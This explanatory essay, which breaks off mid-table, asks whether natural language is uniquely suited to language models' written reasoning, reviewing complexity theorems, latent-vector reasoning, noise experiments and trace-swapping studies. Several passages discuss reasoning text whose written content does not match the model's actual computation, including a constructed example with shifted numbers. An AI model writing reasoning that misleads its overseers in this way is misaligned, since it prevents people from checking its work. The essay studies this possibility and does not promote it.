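# Is Natural Language Uniquely Suitable for the Computations in Language Models' Reasoning Text?

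## What is reasoning text, and what would make language specially suited to it?

Large language models are programs that continue a text one small piece at a time, and most current ones can write out intermediate work before they answer. For example, if asked how many tennis balls Roger has after starting with five and buying two cans of three, a model may first write that two cans of three make six balls and that five plus six is eleven, and only then answer 11. This written work is commonly called chain of thought, and it reads like a person thinking aloud. It becomes part of the model's input as the model continues, and on hard problems the same model often gives far better answers after writing it than when answering immediately.

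Developers now treat the amount of reasoning text a model writes as a setting. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, lists results for the same model in modes named Non-Think, High and Max. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most of the gains in capability since GPT-4 to written reasoning, and a smaller part to better reasoning without it. That estimate is rough because it compares growth rates from two different collections of tasks, but few people in the field would dispute that written reasoning contributed more.

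There is no obvious reason for a numerical network to use English. A model could in principle keep its intermediate results in code, in symbols of its own, or in the lists of numbers it already computes with. Whether words do something there that these alternatives could not is a harder question than it looks, and answering it first requires some background.

### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. To produce the next token, it performs a forward pass, which is one run of the network over all the tokens so far. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises one after another. These lists are called hidden vectors. A mechanism called attention lets the computation at one position use the vectors from earlier positions. *Mechanistic Indicators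 of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes attention as a specialised kind of information retrieval. The network uses the top layer's vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program then picks a token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and starts the next pass.

A language model has a fixed number of layers, so each pass applies the same number of successive processing steps to a hard question as to an easy one.

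Developers train language models in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which they adjust the network to predict human-written text. They minimise the sum over positions i of −log p(i), where p(i) is the probability the model gave to the actual token at position i. Later they often add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole attempts at a problem, and developers use a rule to score the attempts and update the model to make the better-scoring ones more likely.

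The scoring rule may ignore the intermediate text. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) says the company DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, with rewards only for a correct answer and a correct format. The model reasoned well, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's text was hard to read and mixed languages. For the version intended for users, DeepSeek added training on conversational examples and a reward for staying in one language.

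### From scratchpads to chains of thought

Around 2021, language models could write a correct Python program and then fail to predict its output. The practice of letting a model write before it answers grew out of this failure. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, attributed the failure to the single forward pass, which allows the same amount of computation however long the program runs. They let the model write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before answering. For 29 + 57, the training text shows 9 + 7 giving a 6 and a carry of 1, then 2 + 5 plus the carry giving 8, and finally the answer, 86.

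With the scratchpad, a model trained to evaluate polynomials rose from 31.8% to 50.7% correct, and a larger model that saw only four worked examples rose from 8.8% to 20.1%. But when trained on 374 human-written Python problems, models that wrote out each step of the program's run got 5% of test problems right, while models that answered directly got 10%. The step-by-step models improved a good deal with more training data, including runs of programs that the model itself had written.

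These scratchpads contained little prose, mostly digits, carry marks and lists of variables with their current values. About a month later, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) made prose central in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, defining a chain of thought as "a series of intermediate natural language reasoning steps". Without training the model further, they put eight worked examples before each question, and the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B rose from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems.

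Wei and colleagues may also have been the first in this line of work to compare prose with other kinds of intermediate text. When the examples showed only an equation before the answer, the models improved little on GSM8K, though they did improve on one- and two-step problems. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first half of a ping-pong session and 25% more in the second half. Limited to an equation, LaMDA 137B wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6. In prose, it worked out that 25% more than 4 is 5, and that the total is 9. When the examples showed a row of dots as long as the equation, the models did about as well as with no intermediate text, so extra tokens alone did not help.

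Wei and colleagues took this as a sign that expressing the steps in natural language has some use. That is a fair conclusion about the models they tested, but they only prompted those models and did not train them to use equations or dots. Pretraining, by contrast, had presumably included a great deal of arithmetic explained in sentences. The comparison therefore shows which medium a 2022 model could use most easily without further training, not how much reasoning the other media could support.

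### Tokens as state

If the written steps help, what are they for the model? Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, answer that they are state: the information that one step of a computation leaves for the next. They write the generation of text as a single rule applied over and over:

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

S(0) is the user's input, and S(k) is the whole sequence of tokens after k rounds. M is the model, treated as a function that takes a sequence and returns one token. Real models pick tokens with some randomness, so Levy and colleagues count the random seed as part of the input. The sign ⊕ means "followed by". Each round runs the model on everything written so far and adds one token to the end. If S(0) is the question about the tennis balls and the first new token is "Roger", then S(1) is the question followed by "Roger".

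Their analogy for this is a person alone in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was on entering the room. Between resets, the person has time to read the board, think and add one word. Such a person would write down intermediate results, but much of the thinking would never reach the board, because several mental steps may go into a single word. The notes need only make sense to the writer on the next reading, so they could be abbreviations or apparent gibberish. A stranger who read the board as an essay could easily misunderstand it.

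Reasoning tokens are the tokens a model writes before its final answer, considered as something the model uses. Reasoning text is the same tokens as a person reads them, by their ordinary meaning. The way the model uses the tokens could be completely different from what that meaning suggests, and Levy and colleagues use the Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in counting problems, to show how.

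The sequence begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To get the next number, one writes the numbers so far in a row, writes them again below in reverse, multiplies each pair and adds up the products. From 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 this gives

1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42.

A simple function can stand in for the model. It receives the request for the sixth Catalan number together with the numbers so far, computes the next one and appends it. After six rounds it has written 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The function used all of the first five numbers to compute 42, but the list doesn't show how, because it leaves out the products. Someone who didn't know the rule would have to guess it. A different function might compute two numbers per round and write down only the second, which would leave gaps in the list but still give the right result.

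In the second version of the example, the function adds 10 to every number it writes, so the list becomes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. At each round the function subtracts 10 from the numbers it finds, multiplies and adds as before, then writes the result plus 10. At the end it subtracts 10 from 52 and reports 42. The computation and the answer are unchanged, but every written number is false if taken at face value. A reader who checked the list against the Catalan sequence would conclude that the program had made an error at every step.

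This shows only what is possible. Levy and colleagues constructed the shifted function by hand rather than finding it in a trained model. Every round also includes subtractions and an addition that the plain version doesn't need. Whether training ever leads real models to do this extra computation is an empirical question.

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) offers a little evidence on how well people understand the reasoning text that models write. The study used text from two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solving GSM8K problems. The researchers deleted one earlier sentence at a time, had the model regenerate a later sentence, and recorded whether its content changed. They then showed 80 people the later sentence with four earlier ones and asked which of the four it had depended on. Over 50 questions, participants were right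 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They did better on DeepSeek-R1's text (37.8%) than on Qwen-3's (20.9%).

One of the study's own examples suggests caution about reading this as proof that the words mean something else to the model. The later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." It depended on the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", while deleting an earlier sentence that mentioned the 60 metres made no difference. The question also gave the 60 metres, so that deletion did not remove the fact. Deleting the "Hmm" sentence changed which remark came next. The participants were bad at predicting such effects, which counts against treating the text as a plain record of what led to what, but is much weaker evidence for anything like the hidden shift by 10.

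### What else passes between the rounds

Levy and colleagues say that only the token sequence carries information between rounds. This claim is too strong if taken literally, and they partly correct it themselves.

To avoid rerunning the network over the whole text for each new token, the program stores vectors from earlier positions in a KV (key-value) cache. At each attention layer, every token contributes a key and a value, and a later token weights the stored values according to their keys (*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, 2026). Later positions therefore receive more from an earlier position than the word it produced. If the network computes a subtotal in its middle layers while it writes "so", later positions may be able to read that subtotal even though no token states it.

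However, the tokens fully determine the stored vectors. According to a lemma in *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025), if two texts share their first n symbols, the network's first n hidden vectors are the same at every layer, whatever comes afterwards. One could therefore delete the cache and recover the same vectors by running the network over the same tokens. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) describes the cache as an exact internal state of the system. This is consistent with the lemma, because the tokens determine that state and the cache stores it so that the network doesn't have to recompute it.

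The more important restriction is that attention carries information only upward through the layers. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) describes two routes by which information gets from one position to a later one. The first is attention, through which a vector at one layer can affect the next layer up at later positions, and through it the layers above. In a 40-layer network, if a result first appears at layer 30, only layers 31 to 40 can use it at later positions. If it first appears at the top layer, no layer at later positions can use it through attention. The second route is the written token. The top vector yields probabilities, the program picks a token, and that token enters at the bottom of the network in the next pass.

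This second route is the only way for information to get from later layers back to earlier ones, and it carries little. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log₂(100,000) bits, or about 17, while a hidden vector consists of many numbers. Tirosh and colleagues cite experiments on two-step questions, where models sometimes worked out the first step in too late a layer to complete the second. The experimenters fixed up to 66% of these failures by feeding the vector from the late layer back into an earlier one.

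We can change the whiteboard analogy to match. The person in the room may keep private notes, but each ten-second round has numbered stages, and a note made in one stage can be read only in higher-numbered stages, whether in that round or a later one. No stage can read notes from the last stage, so the person's work in that stage survives only as the word on the board.

A long computation in which each step depends on the previous one therefore has to go through written tokens. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer input makes the computation of a single pass wider but never deeper, whereas writing T tokens sends the information through T passes in sequence. When they erased the reasoning text of open reasoning models on two sets of competition mathematics, MATH-500 and AIME, accuracy fell by 0.52 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their theorems concern the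 content of the reasoning text in whatever form the model uses it, so they don't require that humans be able to read it.

Wang (2026) argues in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* that researchers should by default look for reasoning in the changing hidden vectors and treat the written text as secondary. Wang offers this as a working hypothesis and allows that the answer may differ by task. This view differs from that of He and colleagues less than the title suggests, because most of the computation can happen inside the forward passes while the tokens still link one pass to the next. Wang also separately considers the possibility that most of the apparent gain from reasoning text comes from the additional serial computation and little from the form in which results are passed on, in which case the choice of English would hardly matter.

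### Three claims in one question

In section 6.2 of their paper, Levy and colleagues ask whether all media are equally expressive, or whether natural language is "particularly well-suited for encoding the kinds of computations that LLMs perform". A medium is the form in which a model keeps its state, such as sentences, formal notation, invented symbols or vectors. They hypothesize that pretraining on human text biases models toward state whose ordinary meaning matches how the model uses it, but they leave the question open.

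"Uniquely suitable" can mean at least three things, and much of the confusion in this area comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

The claim that natural language is uniquely suitable can mean that no other medium can express the computations. This claim needs a proof, and a single counterexample would refute it. The scratchpads of Nye and colleagues, which worked through long addition in digits and carry marks, already count against it. People sometimes defend a weaker claim instead, that natural language is expressive enough to encode reasoning states and intermediate results. *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models* (2025) calls this a critical assumption behind chain of thought. It may be true, but it doesn't rule out other media that are also expressive enough.

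It can also be a claim about learning, that current models learn to use language better than any other medium. Proofs are little help in testing this. One has to train comparable models on the same problems in different media and compare their scores, and each result is specific to the model, the method and the amount of training. In the Python experiments of Nye and colleagues, for example, the results from training on 374 problems alone would have suggested that writing out program runs made performance worse. Pretraining also gives models more practice with words, so if they score higher with sentences, the reason may be what they have read before rather than anything about sentences.

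The claim can also be that natural language is the only medium in which the ordinary meaning of what the model writes matches how the model uses it. Scores can't test this. The plain Catalan list and the shifted one lead to the right answer equally often, but only in the plain one does the model use the words with their ordinary meanings. Telling them apart requires an intervention, such as changing a written number and checking whether the later steps change as its ordinary meaning would predict. Vectors and newly invented symbols have no ordinary meaning, so language beats them almost by definition. Its serious rivals are code, equations and the other notations that people already read.

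The format in which a model reasons best may not be the one that shows its reasoning most accurately. For example, one model might reason best in English but use words with private meanings, while another might reason a little worse in Python but write code in which every line does exactly what it appears to do.

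## What can words, other symbols and vectors each express in principle?

Mathematics can settle only one of the three claims, the one about what other media can express. Natural language is not unique in this respect, because an alphabet of two meaningless symbols can express everything that words can. Vectors probably need fewer steps than words or symbols on some problems. The proofs also show the steps and size each medium requires and how sensitive it is to error.

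### How much a token and a vector can hold

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 16.6 bits. A hidden vector of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, nominally holds 65,536 bits, as much as about 3,950 tokens. In *The Latent Space*, a survey of work on computing in vectors, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) base much of their case on how little information each token can carry. They also claim, without testing it, that most words in a reasoning text keep it grammatical and coherent but contribute little substance.

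Neither figure is close to what a model can use. Tokens would carry 16.6 bits each only if all were equally likely, and text is far more predictable than that. If the earlier tokens make the next one 99% certain, writing it conveys log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.015 bits. Bits also don't measure the work that a token saves. A reader with unlimited time could work out that 17 × 24 is 408, so seeing the answer would give them no new information, but a model may need to write it down before it can continue.

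A vector can express only as much as the network can read back from it. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) measured this limit by adjusting input vectors until a model could reproduce a given text from them. In the best case, one vector was enough for 1,568 tokens. A Llama-3.2-1B vector has 2,048 numbers and could in theory hold about 1,931 tokens, but the model needed 16 vectors for 7,168 tokens, or one for every 448. Even that figure overstates how much text each vector stored, because the model filled in the predictable parts from its own knowledge of language.

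The researchers also optimised a separate vector for each text, using the text itself, whereas a model in the middle of a problem has to compute its vector in a single pass. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) raises the further doubt that perfect reconstruction may come from brittle steering, in which the vector captures the model's attention and forces out the right words without holding information that the model could use for anything else.

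Noise also limits what a vector can express. *MUX* (Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to pack several tokens into one vector without loss. Each token in the vocabulary has its own coordinate, and the method adds up the tokens of a short span with a different weight for each position. With equal weights, "2 2 5" and "2 5 2" would give the same vector, with 2/3 on the token 2 and 1/3 on the token 5. With weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, the token 2 gets 6/7 in the first span and 5/7 in the second, so the vectors differ. Suleymanzade and colleagues prove that recovery is exact whenever no two sets of positions have the same total weight. But if each weight is half the one before, the last token in a span of 12 has a weight of only 1/4,095, and a small error is enough to hide it.

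So vectors can carry much more per step than tokens can, though nobody knows how much more in practice. Given enough room, a model could still write out the contents of any vector in tokens, because a vector in a real computer is a string of bits.

### What written steps add

Theorists study what a model can compute by comparing it with a Boolean circuit, a fixed network of simple gates such as AND and OR that turns input bits into output bits. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates from an input to an output. Gates at the same depth can work at the same time, so depth measures how long a parallel computer would take.

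Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of network whose fixed number of layers makes it resemble a shallow circuit. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ if it answers without writing out steps. These are the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve when their gates may include majority votes and the number of gates grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the input length n.

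TC⁰ includes adding and multiplying long numbers. It probably does not include tracking the order of five cards through a long list of rearrangements applied one after another. Nobody has proved that it doesn't, and many results in this area rest on similar standard but unproved assumptions.

Written steps remove the limit. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that a transformer of constant depth that writes about T tokens can compute anything a circuit of T gates can, for any polynomial T. Circuits of polynomial size can solve every problem that an ordinary program solves in polynomial time, so a transformer can also solve these problems by writing polynomially many tokens. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) restates and extends the theorem.

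In this construction, the model works through the circuit one gate at a time. At each step, attention fetches the gate's input values from where the model wrote them earlier, the rest of the network computes the gate's output, and the model writes it as a 0 or a 1. Xu and Sato's version allows pieces larger than single gates, so the tennis-ball problem takes two steps, 2 × 3 = 6 and 5 + 6 = 11.

If the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input length n, the model still stays within TC⁰. For example, an input of 1,000 symbols allows about ten steps. If each step writes a 0 or a 1, only 1,024 texts are possible, and a shallow circuit can check all of them at once and keep the one the model would have written.

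These proofs don't depend on what the symbols mean. They would still hold if the model wrote "cat" and "dog" in place of 1 and 0. The theorems explain why writing things down helps a network of fixed depth, but they give no reason to prefer English to any other finite alphabet.

### Where vectors need fewer steps

Coconut, a design by Hao and colleagues, uses the top layer's hidden vector at each reasoning step as the input at the next position, instead of choosing a token. Looped transformers go further and feed the vectors from every position back to the bottom of the network for another pass.

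Xu and Sato prove that both designs can evaluate a circuit layer by layer, whereas a model that writes tokens evaluates it gate by gate. For example, a knockout tournament with 1,024 players has 1,023 matches but only ten rounds. If each match is a gate and each round is a layer, the written version takes 1,023 steps and the vector version takes ten. But the vectors must hold all the results of a round at once, so they must get wider as the problem grows.

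Latent reasoning with about (log n)ᵏ rounds can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, the class of problems that circuits of depth (log n)ᵏ solve. Written reasoning with the same number of steps can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹. This is a gap only if the two classes differ, which is again a standard but unproven assumption.

Xu and Sato also trained small models on four problems that a parallel computer can solve quickly. They used only looped transformers for the vector side, because they found Coconut harder to train.

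| Problem | Looped, 4 rounds | Looped, 8 rounds | Written, 8 steps | Written, 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining a series of rearrangements | 0.8% | 100% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Connectivity in a graph | 95.8% | 99.0% | 81.0% | 100% |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.4% | 99.7% | 47.3% | 82.5% |
| Edit distance between two strings | 72.9% | 90.7% | 76.5% | 94.8% |

The looped models needed fewer rounds, as the theory predicts. But when given 64 steps, the models that wrote out their steps did at least as well as the looped models on every problem except arithmetic. A round also takes more computation than a written step, because the looped model recomputes every position. Xu and Sato argue that the waiting time is still comparable, because modern hardware handles that kind of work efficiently.

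### A small graph, solved twice

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, show in detail how one vector can replace several written steps. They study the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one node of a graph to another. For example, the problem might be to decide whether a path leads from a to e in a graph with five nodes and four one-way links: a to b, a to c, b to d and c to e.

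In written steps, a model might write that a leads to b, b leads to d, d leads nowhere, a also leads to c, and c leads to e. It has then found a path from a to e in five steps. If it happened to try c first, it would need only two. On a larger graph with many branches, a model that follows one path at a time may spend most of its steps on dead ends.

For the vector version, give each node its own coordinate, in the order a, b, c, d, e. The starting vector is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which stands for a alone. Attention now compares this vector with the starting node of every link. The links a to b and a to c match. If attention spreads evenly over them, it adds half of b and half of c, which gives (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). A threshold then sets every number above a small cut-off to 1 and every other number to 0, and the network rescales the vector to length 1:

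(0.58, 0.58, 0.58, 0, 0)

This one vector holds a, b and c together. In the next round all four links match, so attention adds a quarter each of b, c, d and e. After the threshold and the rescaling, all five numbers are 0.45. The number for e is no longer zero, so a path leads to e. The computation took two rounds and did not require choosing between b and c.

Zhu and colleagues prove that a transformer with only two layers can do this for any graph up to a set size, in a number of rounds equal to the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between two connected nodes. With written tokens, the best known method for a constant-depth transformer takes on the order of n² steps for n nodes. Both figures describe known methods, and a faster method using written tokens may exist. A person would probably write down each node once, on finding it, and so make at most n entries. It is unclear whether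 a constant-depth transformer can solve the problem in so few steps, and Zhu and colleagues leave a lower bound for tokens to future work.

A single symbol could also hold several nodes at once, if the vocabulary had one for "b and c", for example. But covering every possible set of n nodes takes 2ⁿ symbols, or 32 for five nodes and more than a billion for 30. The vector needs only one coordinate per node. In the construction, that means at least one per token in the vocabulary, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would need vectors with far more than 4,096 coordinates. Zhu and colleagues suggest that using nearly perpendicular directions could reduce the number of coordinates needed. This would cause some interference between nodes.

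They also trained a two-layer Coconut-type model on graph problems that take three or four hops, and it solved nearly all of them. Models trained to write their steps solved about 75% with two layers and 83% with twelve, while guessing would solve 50%. These results don't establish whether trained models generally search in parallel as the construction does.

### What random choices make possible

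Choosing a token discards information, but the choice can be random, and randomness is useful. Suppose a logical formula has 40 variables, and we want to know how many of the roughly one trillion ways of setting them make it true. Checking every setting would take far too long, but we can check a random sample and estimate the total from the share that make the formula true. For some kinds of formula, more sophisticated sampling keeps the estimate accurate even when very few settings do. A model that writes tokens can do the sampling by picking 0s and 1s at random and recording the result of each check.

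Xu and Sato call an estimate good if it lies within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ and can be computed in time polynomial in the input length, 1/ε and log(1/δ). They prove that written steps can produce such estimates for some problems where latent reasoning cannot, provided that some of these problems have an efficient randomised method and no efficient deterministic one. This condition is more doubtful than the earlier assumptions, because many complexity theorists suspect that any efficient randomised algorithm can be made deterministic with only a modest slowdown, which would eliminate the gap.

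The result also depends on how Xu and Sato define latent reasoning. Their latent models choose at random only when producing an output token and compute deterministically in between. The theorem doesn't cover a design that mixes random numbers into its vectors. The advantage therefore comes from randomness, which ordinary language models get from choosing tokens. In a test on colouring graphs, the model that reasoned in text came closer to covering all valid colourings evenly than the looped model, which concentrated on a smaller set.

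### Does choosing a token clean up errors?

Writing discrete tokens can stop small errors from accumulating, much as retyping a legible page removes the blur that repeated photocopying would worsen. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026) make this argument in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*. If noise disturbs the scores from which a model picks its next token but doesn't change which token scores highest, the model writes the same token it would have written anyway, and the next pass starts without that noise. They prove that such noise never alters the chain, though the proof is short because they define the noise as too weak to change any choice.

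The amount of noise needed to change a model's choice of token depends on the top token's probability. If that probability is p, the token's score exceeds the runner-up's by at least ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 4.6 when p is 0.99 and only 0.4 when p is 0.6.

Vector feedback has no such built-in correction. Suppose each step adds fresh noise of variance σ² to each of d coordinates, and multiplies the error already present by a factor L. After M steps the expected squared error is

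dσ² × (1 − L^(2M)) / (1 − L²).

With L = 1.2, the squared error after six steps is 18 times that of a single step, and after 20 steps it is more than 3,300 times. With L = 0.8, the squared error never exceeds 2.8 times that of a single step. Zou and colleagues' formula implies that error levels off whenever L is below 1, although they write that it accumulates even when the steps are stable. The argument against vectors depends on whether trained models amplify errors or damp them, which the theorem does not determine.

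A network can also clean up its vectors without producing a token. For example, the threshold in Zhu and colleagues' construction deletes the faint traces of wrong nodes after every round. Tokens don't protect against an error large enough to change which token the model picks, and after such an error the model continues from a wrong number. The guarantee also assumes that the model always picks the highest-scoring token. If it samples instead, and the top token has a 99% chance at each of 100 steps, it picks the top token every time in only 37% of runs. The randomness that permits approximate counting therefore weakens the protection from noise, unless the model samples only at the steps that need randomness.

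Several groups have tested the argument by adding noise. Zou and colleagues tested GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the GSM8K word problems. The version that wrote its steps kept its accuracy under weak noise, then dropped sharply as the noise increased, while even weak noise reduced the accuracy of a Coconut version with six latent steps. However, they added the noise in different places in the two models, so the same amount may not have been equally harmful. Noise harmed the Coconut model much less on ProsQA, a set of questions that require searching a graph.

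Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, ran a similar test on the larger Llama-3.2-1B. Their hybrid model, which writes some tokens and passes vectors in between, was more robust than Coconut. *Latent Reasoning via Sentence Embedding Prediction* (2025) reports the same pattern for models that predict a vector for a whole sentence. Turning the vector into words and back made these models more robust than passing it on directly. Vector designs also differ in fragility. *JEPA-Reasoner* (2025) claims that its model, which separates latent reasoning from producing words, resists noise better than Coconut.

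Experiments that inject noise show how a model responds to errors but not how many it makes by itself, and there is less evidence on that second question. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that reconstruction from the latent vectors got worse as the chain went on, and that training the vectors to remain reconstructible countered this drift. In *SCOPE* (2026), a model with 135 million parameters repeatedly applied an operation to a latent state. Beyond two steps, vector feedback gave the right result 1% to 6% of the time, compared with 10% to 15% for a version that converted the values to discrete ones. Both versions did poorly, and the results come from only two runs of a very small model. Longer latent chains can also make results worse for reasons unrelated to noise. *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes models that form an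 answer and then weaken it by continuing to revise.

If tokens do help in this way, it matters which ones. Using Qwen3-1.7B, Zhou and colleagues trained hybrids that wrote out about a fifth of the tokens in each step, and averaged their scores over four sets of arithmetic word problems. The hybrids scored 65.4% when they wrote the most important tokens, as rated by a separate model, 64.1% when they wrote a random selection, and 62.1% when they wrote the least important. Coconut scored 62.0%, and a model that wrote everything scored 71.3%. The gaps between hybrids are small and appear to come from single runs, but they suggest that committing to an arbitrary symbol helps little. The written steps in the training data were equations, such as 600*30/100=180, so these gains did not come from English sentences.

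Learned codes that are not words might work as well, and *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) claims that they too reduce the accumulation of errors. But a model may not use its codes. In *CALR* (2026), replacing a model's codes with codes from other problems left accuracy near 53%, and deleting them lowered it only to 51%. The model was answering from the question and bypassing the codes, so its accuracy doesn't measure how well they carry state.

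### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

The theorems about what each medium can compute show that suitable weights exist, usually by constructing them, but not that training would produce them. They also describe how the required resources grow as problems get longer. Xu and Sato's comparison allows a different network for each input length and wider vectors for larger problems, whereas a real model uses the same weights and vector width for every input.

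Training can matter more than expressive power. Xu and Sato proved that Coconut and looped transformers have the same expressive power in the parallel setting, yet they found one easier to train than the other. Coconut's own results, which Zou and colleagues reproduce, show a larger effect. On ProntoQA, a set of logic questions, Coconut scored 99.8% with its usual staged training and 52.4% without it. On GSM8K, it scored 34.1% with staged training and 14.4% without it, below the 16.5% of a model that answered with no intermediate steps. The architecture was the same in each pair, so the weights that achieved the higher score were also possible without staged training.

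The staged training begins with complete written solutions. At each stage, the developers replace one more written step with vectors, until the model reasons without writing any steps. Zou and colleagues offer a proof that this training is necessary, but they assume that a model without it learns from latent states that are worse than an expert's, which is most of what they set out to show.

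## Does the meaning of the words carry the computation?

The theorems about tokens hold for any symbols, so they can't show how a trained model benefits from the sentences it writes. Wang separates three explanations of why writing before answering helps. The benefit could come from the hidden vectors, from the extra serial computation that each token allows, or from the meaning of the text, as when the model writes that two cans of three balls each contain six balls in total and later uses that statement.

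These explanations overlap, but they predict different results. If the benefit of reasoning text comes from its meaning, changing an intermediate result in the text should change the answer, and unrelated text of the same length should not help. If the benefit comes from extra computation, the unrelated text should help about as much. If it comes from the vectors, interfering with them should affect the answer more than interfering with the words.

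Wang ran tests of this kind on three models, giving each method the same amount of computation. On a cleaned-up version of the GSM8K word problems, methods that act on the vectors beat the next best by 1.9 points. On competition mathematics, methods that use more computation for sampling and search won by 3.4 points. Methods that act on the text won by 2.3 points on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several documents, but the set-up there forced the model to rely on a written plan for looking things up. These gaps are small and depend on which methods are chosen to represent each explanation. A more direct comparison on the word problems found that corrupting the text while preserving selected vectors did 4.9 points less damage than corrupting those vectors while preserving the text. The vectors therefore seem to matter more, but the difference is too small to treat the text as irrelevant.

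"Meaning" is also ambiguous here, because it can refer to the information in a text or to the text's ordinary sense. The Catalan list with 10 added to every number carried all the information the function needed, but not in its ordinary sense. Replacing a model's text with irrelevant text removes both, so it can show only that the model needs information from its text. Rewording the text can help show whether the model interprets that information as we do, because it keeps the ordinary meaning but disturbs any private code.

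### Mazes with the wrong search attached

Some of the strongest evidence against the view that the meaning of the words carries the computation comes from models trained to solve mazes. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find a path through a grid of 30 by 30 cells, some of them walls. Before giving the path, the models wrote a record, or trace, of a search by A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest routes. A* scores each cell by adding the number of steps taken to reach it to an estimate of the steps remaining, and explores the cell with the lowest score next. The estimate here was the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls, so a cell reached in 4 steps that lies 3 columns and 2 rows from the goal scores 4 + 5 = 9. The trace has an entry each time the algorithm adds a cell to its list of cells to explore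 or finishes with one, so a program can check every entry.

The models had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens. They started from random weights and had never been trained on English. One model trained on 500,000 mazes with correct traces and correct paths. Another trained on the same mazes and paths, but each maze was paired with a trace from another maze. A third trained on only the paths. The training mazes had no loops. For each type of maze, the table gives the percentage of 1,000 test mazes for which the model's path was legal and reached the goal.

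| Training text | Same type as in training | Loop-free, many short dead ends | Loop-free, long corridors | Cave-like | Scattered walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |

The model trained on swapped traces did as well as the one trained on correct traces, and far better than the one trained without traces. When the researchers trained on mazes with scattered walls, the swapped model scored 89.1% on mazes of the same type and the correct-trace model scored 56.2%. A second run from different starting weights gave 86.8% and 64.9%. Reinforcement learning then raised the swapped model in the table from 83.3% to 99.5%, and the correct-trace model from 79.9% to 89.6%. All of the swapped model's traces were still invalid.

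In the swapped data, the trace contains no information about the maze in the question. A model that fitted these data perfectly would write traces that didn't depend on the maze, so their tokens could not pass results about the maze from one forward pass to the next. That leaves two possible explanations for the benefit of irrelevant traces. The extra positions may give the network more room for parallel computation. Or the benefit may come during training, because a trace from another maze still shows which cells are neighbours and how distances work, and a network that starts with random weights has to learn this.

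Valmeekam and colleagues emphasise the consistency of the training traces. When they swapped only some of the traces in a smaller training set, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the proportion of swapped traces grew, and finally matched or exceeded the accuracy with correct traces. They conclude that a trace need not be correct to help, which seems right for these mazes. But the experiment gives no evidence of a private code, because a swapped trace contains no information about the maze it is paired with.

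### Arithmetic, where the wrong trace is useless

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), a team that includes members of the maze group, repeated the swap on artificial school mathematics and got a very different result. They trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on problems from iGSM, a program that generates word problems with their exact solutions. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea, and each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that, which makes 21. Each manatee also has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. All arithmetic wraps around at 23, like a clock with 23 hours, so the total of 21 + 18 = 39 organs per manatee becomes 16, and the total of 21 × 16 = 336 organs in the marsh becomes 14.

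This problem takes five operations. The models trained on problems with up to 15 operations, and the table shows the percentage they answered correctly. A program that always answers 0 would score about 15%.

| Training text | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 |
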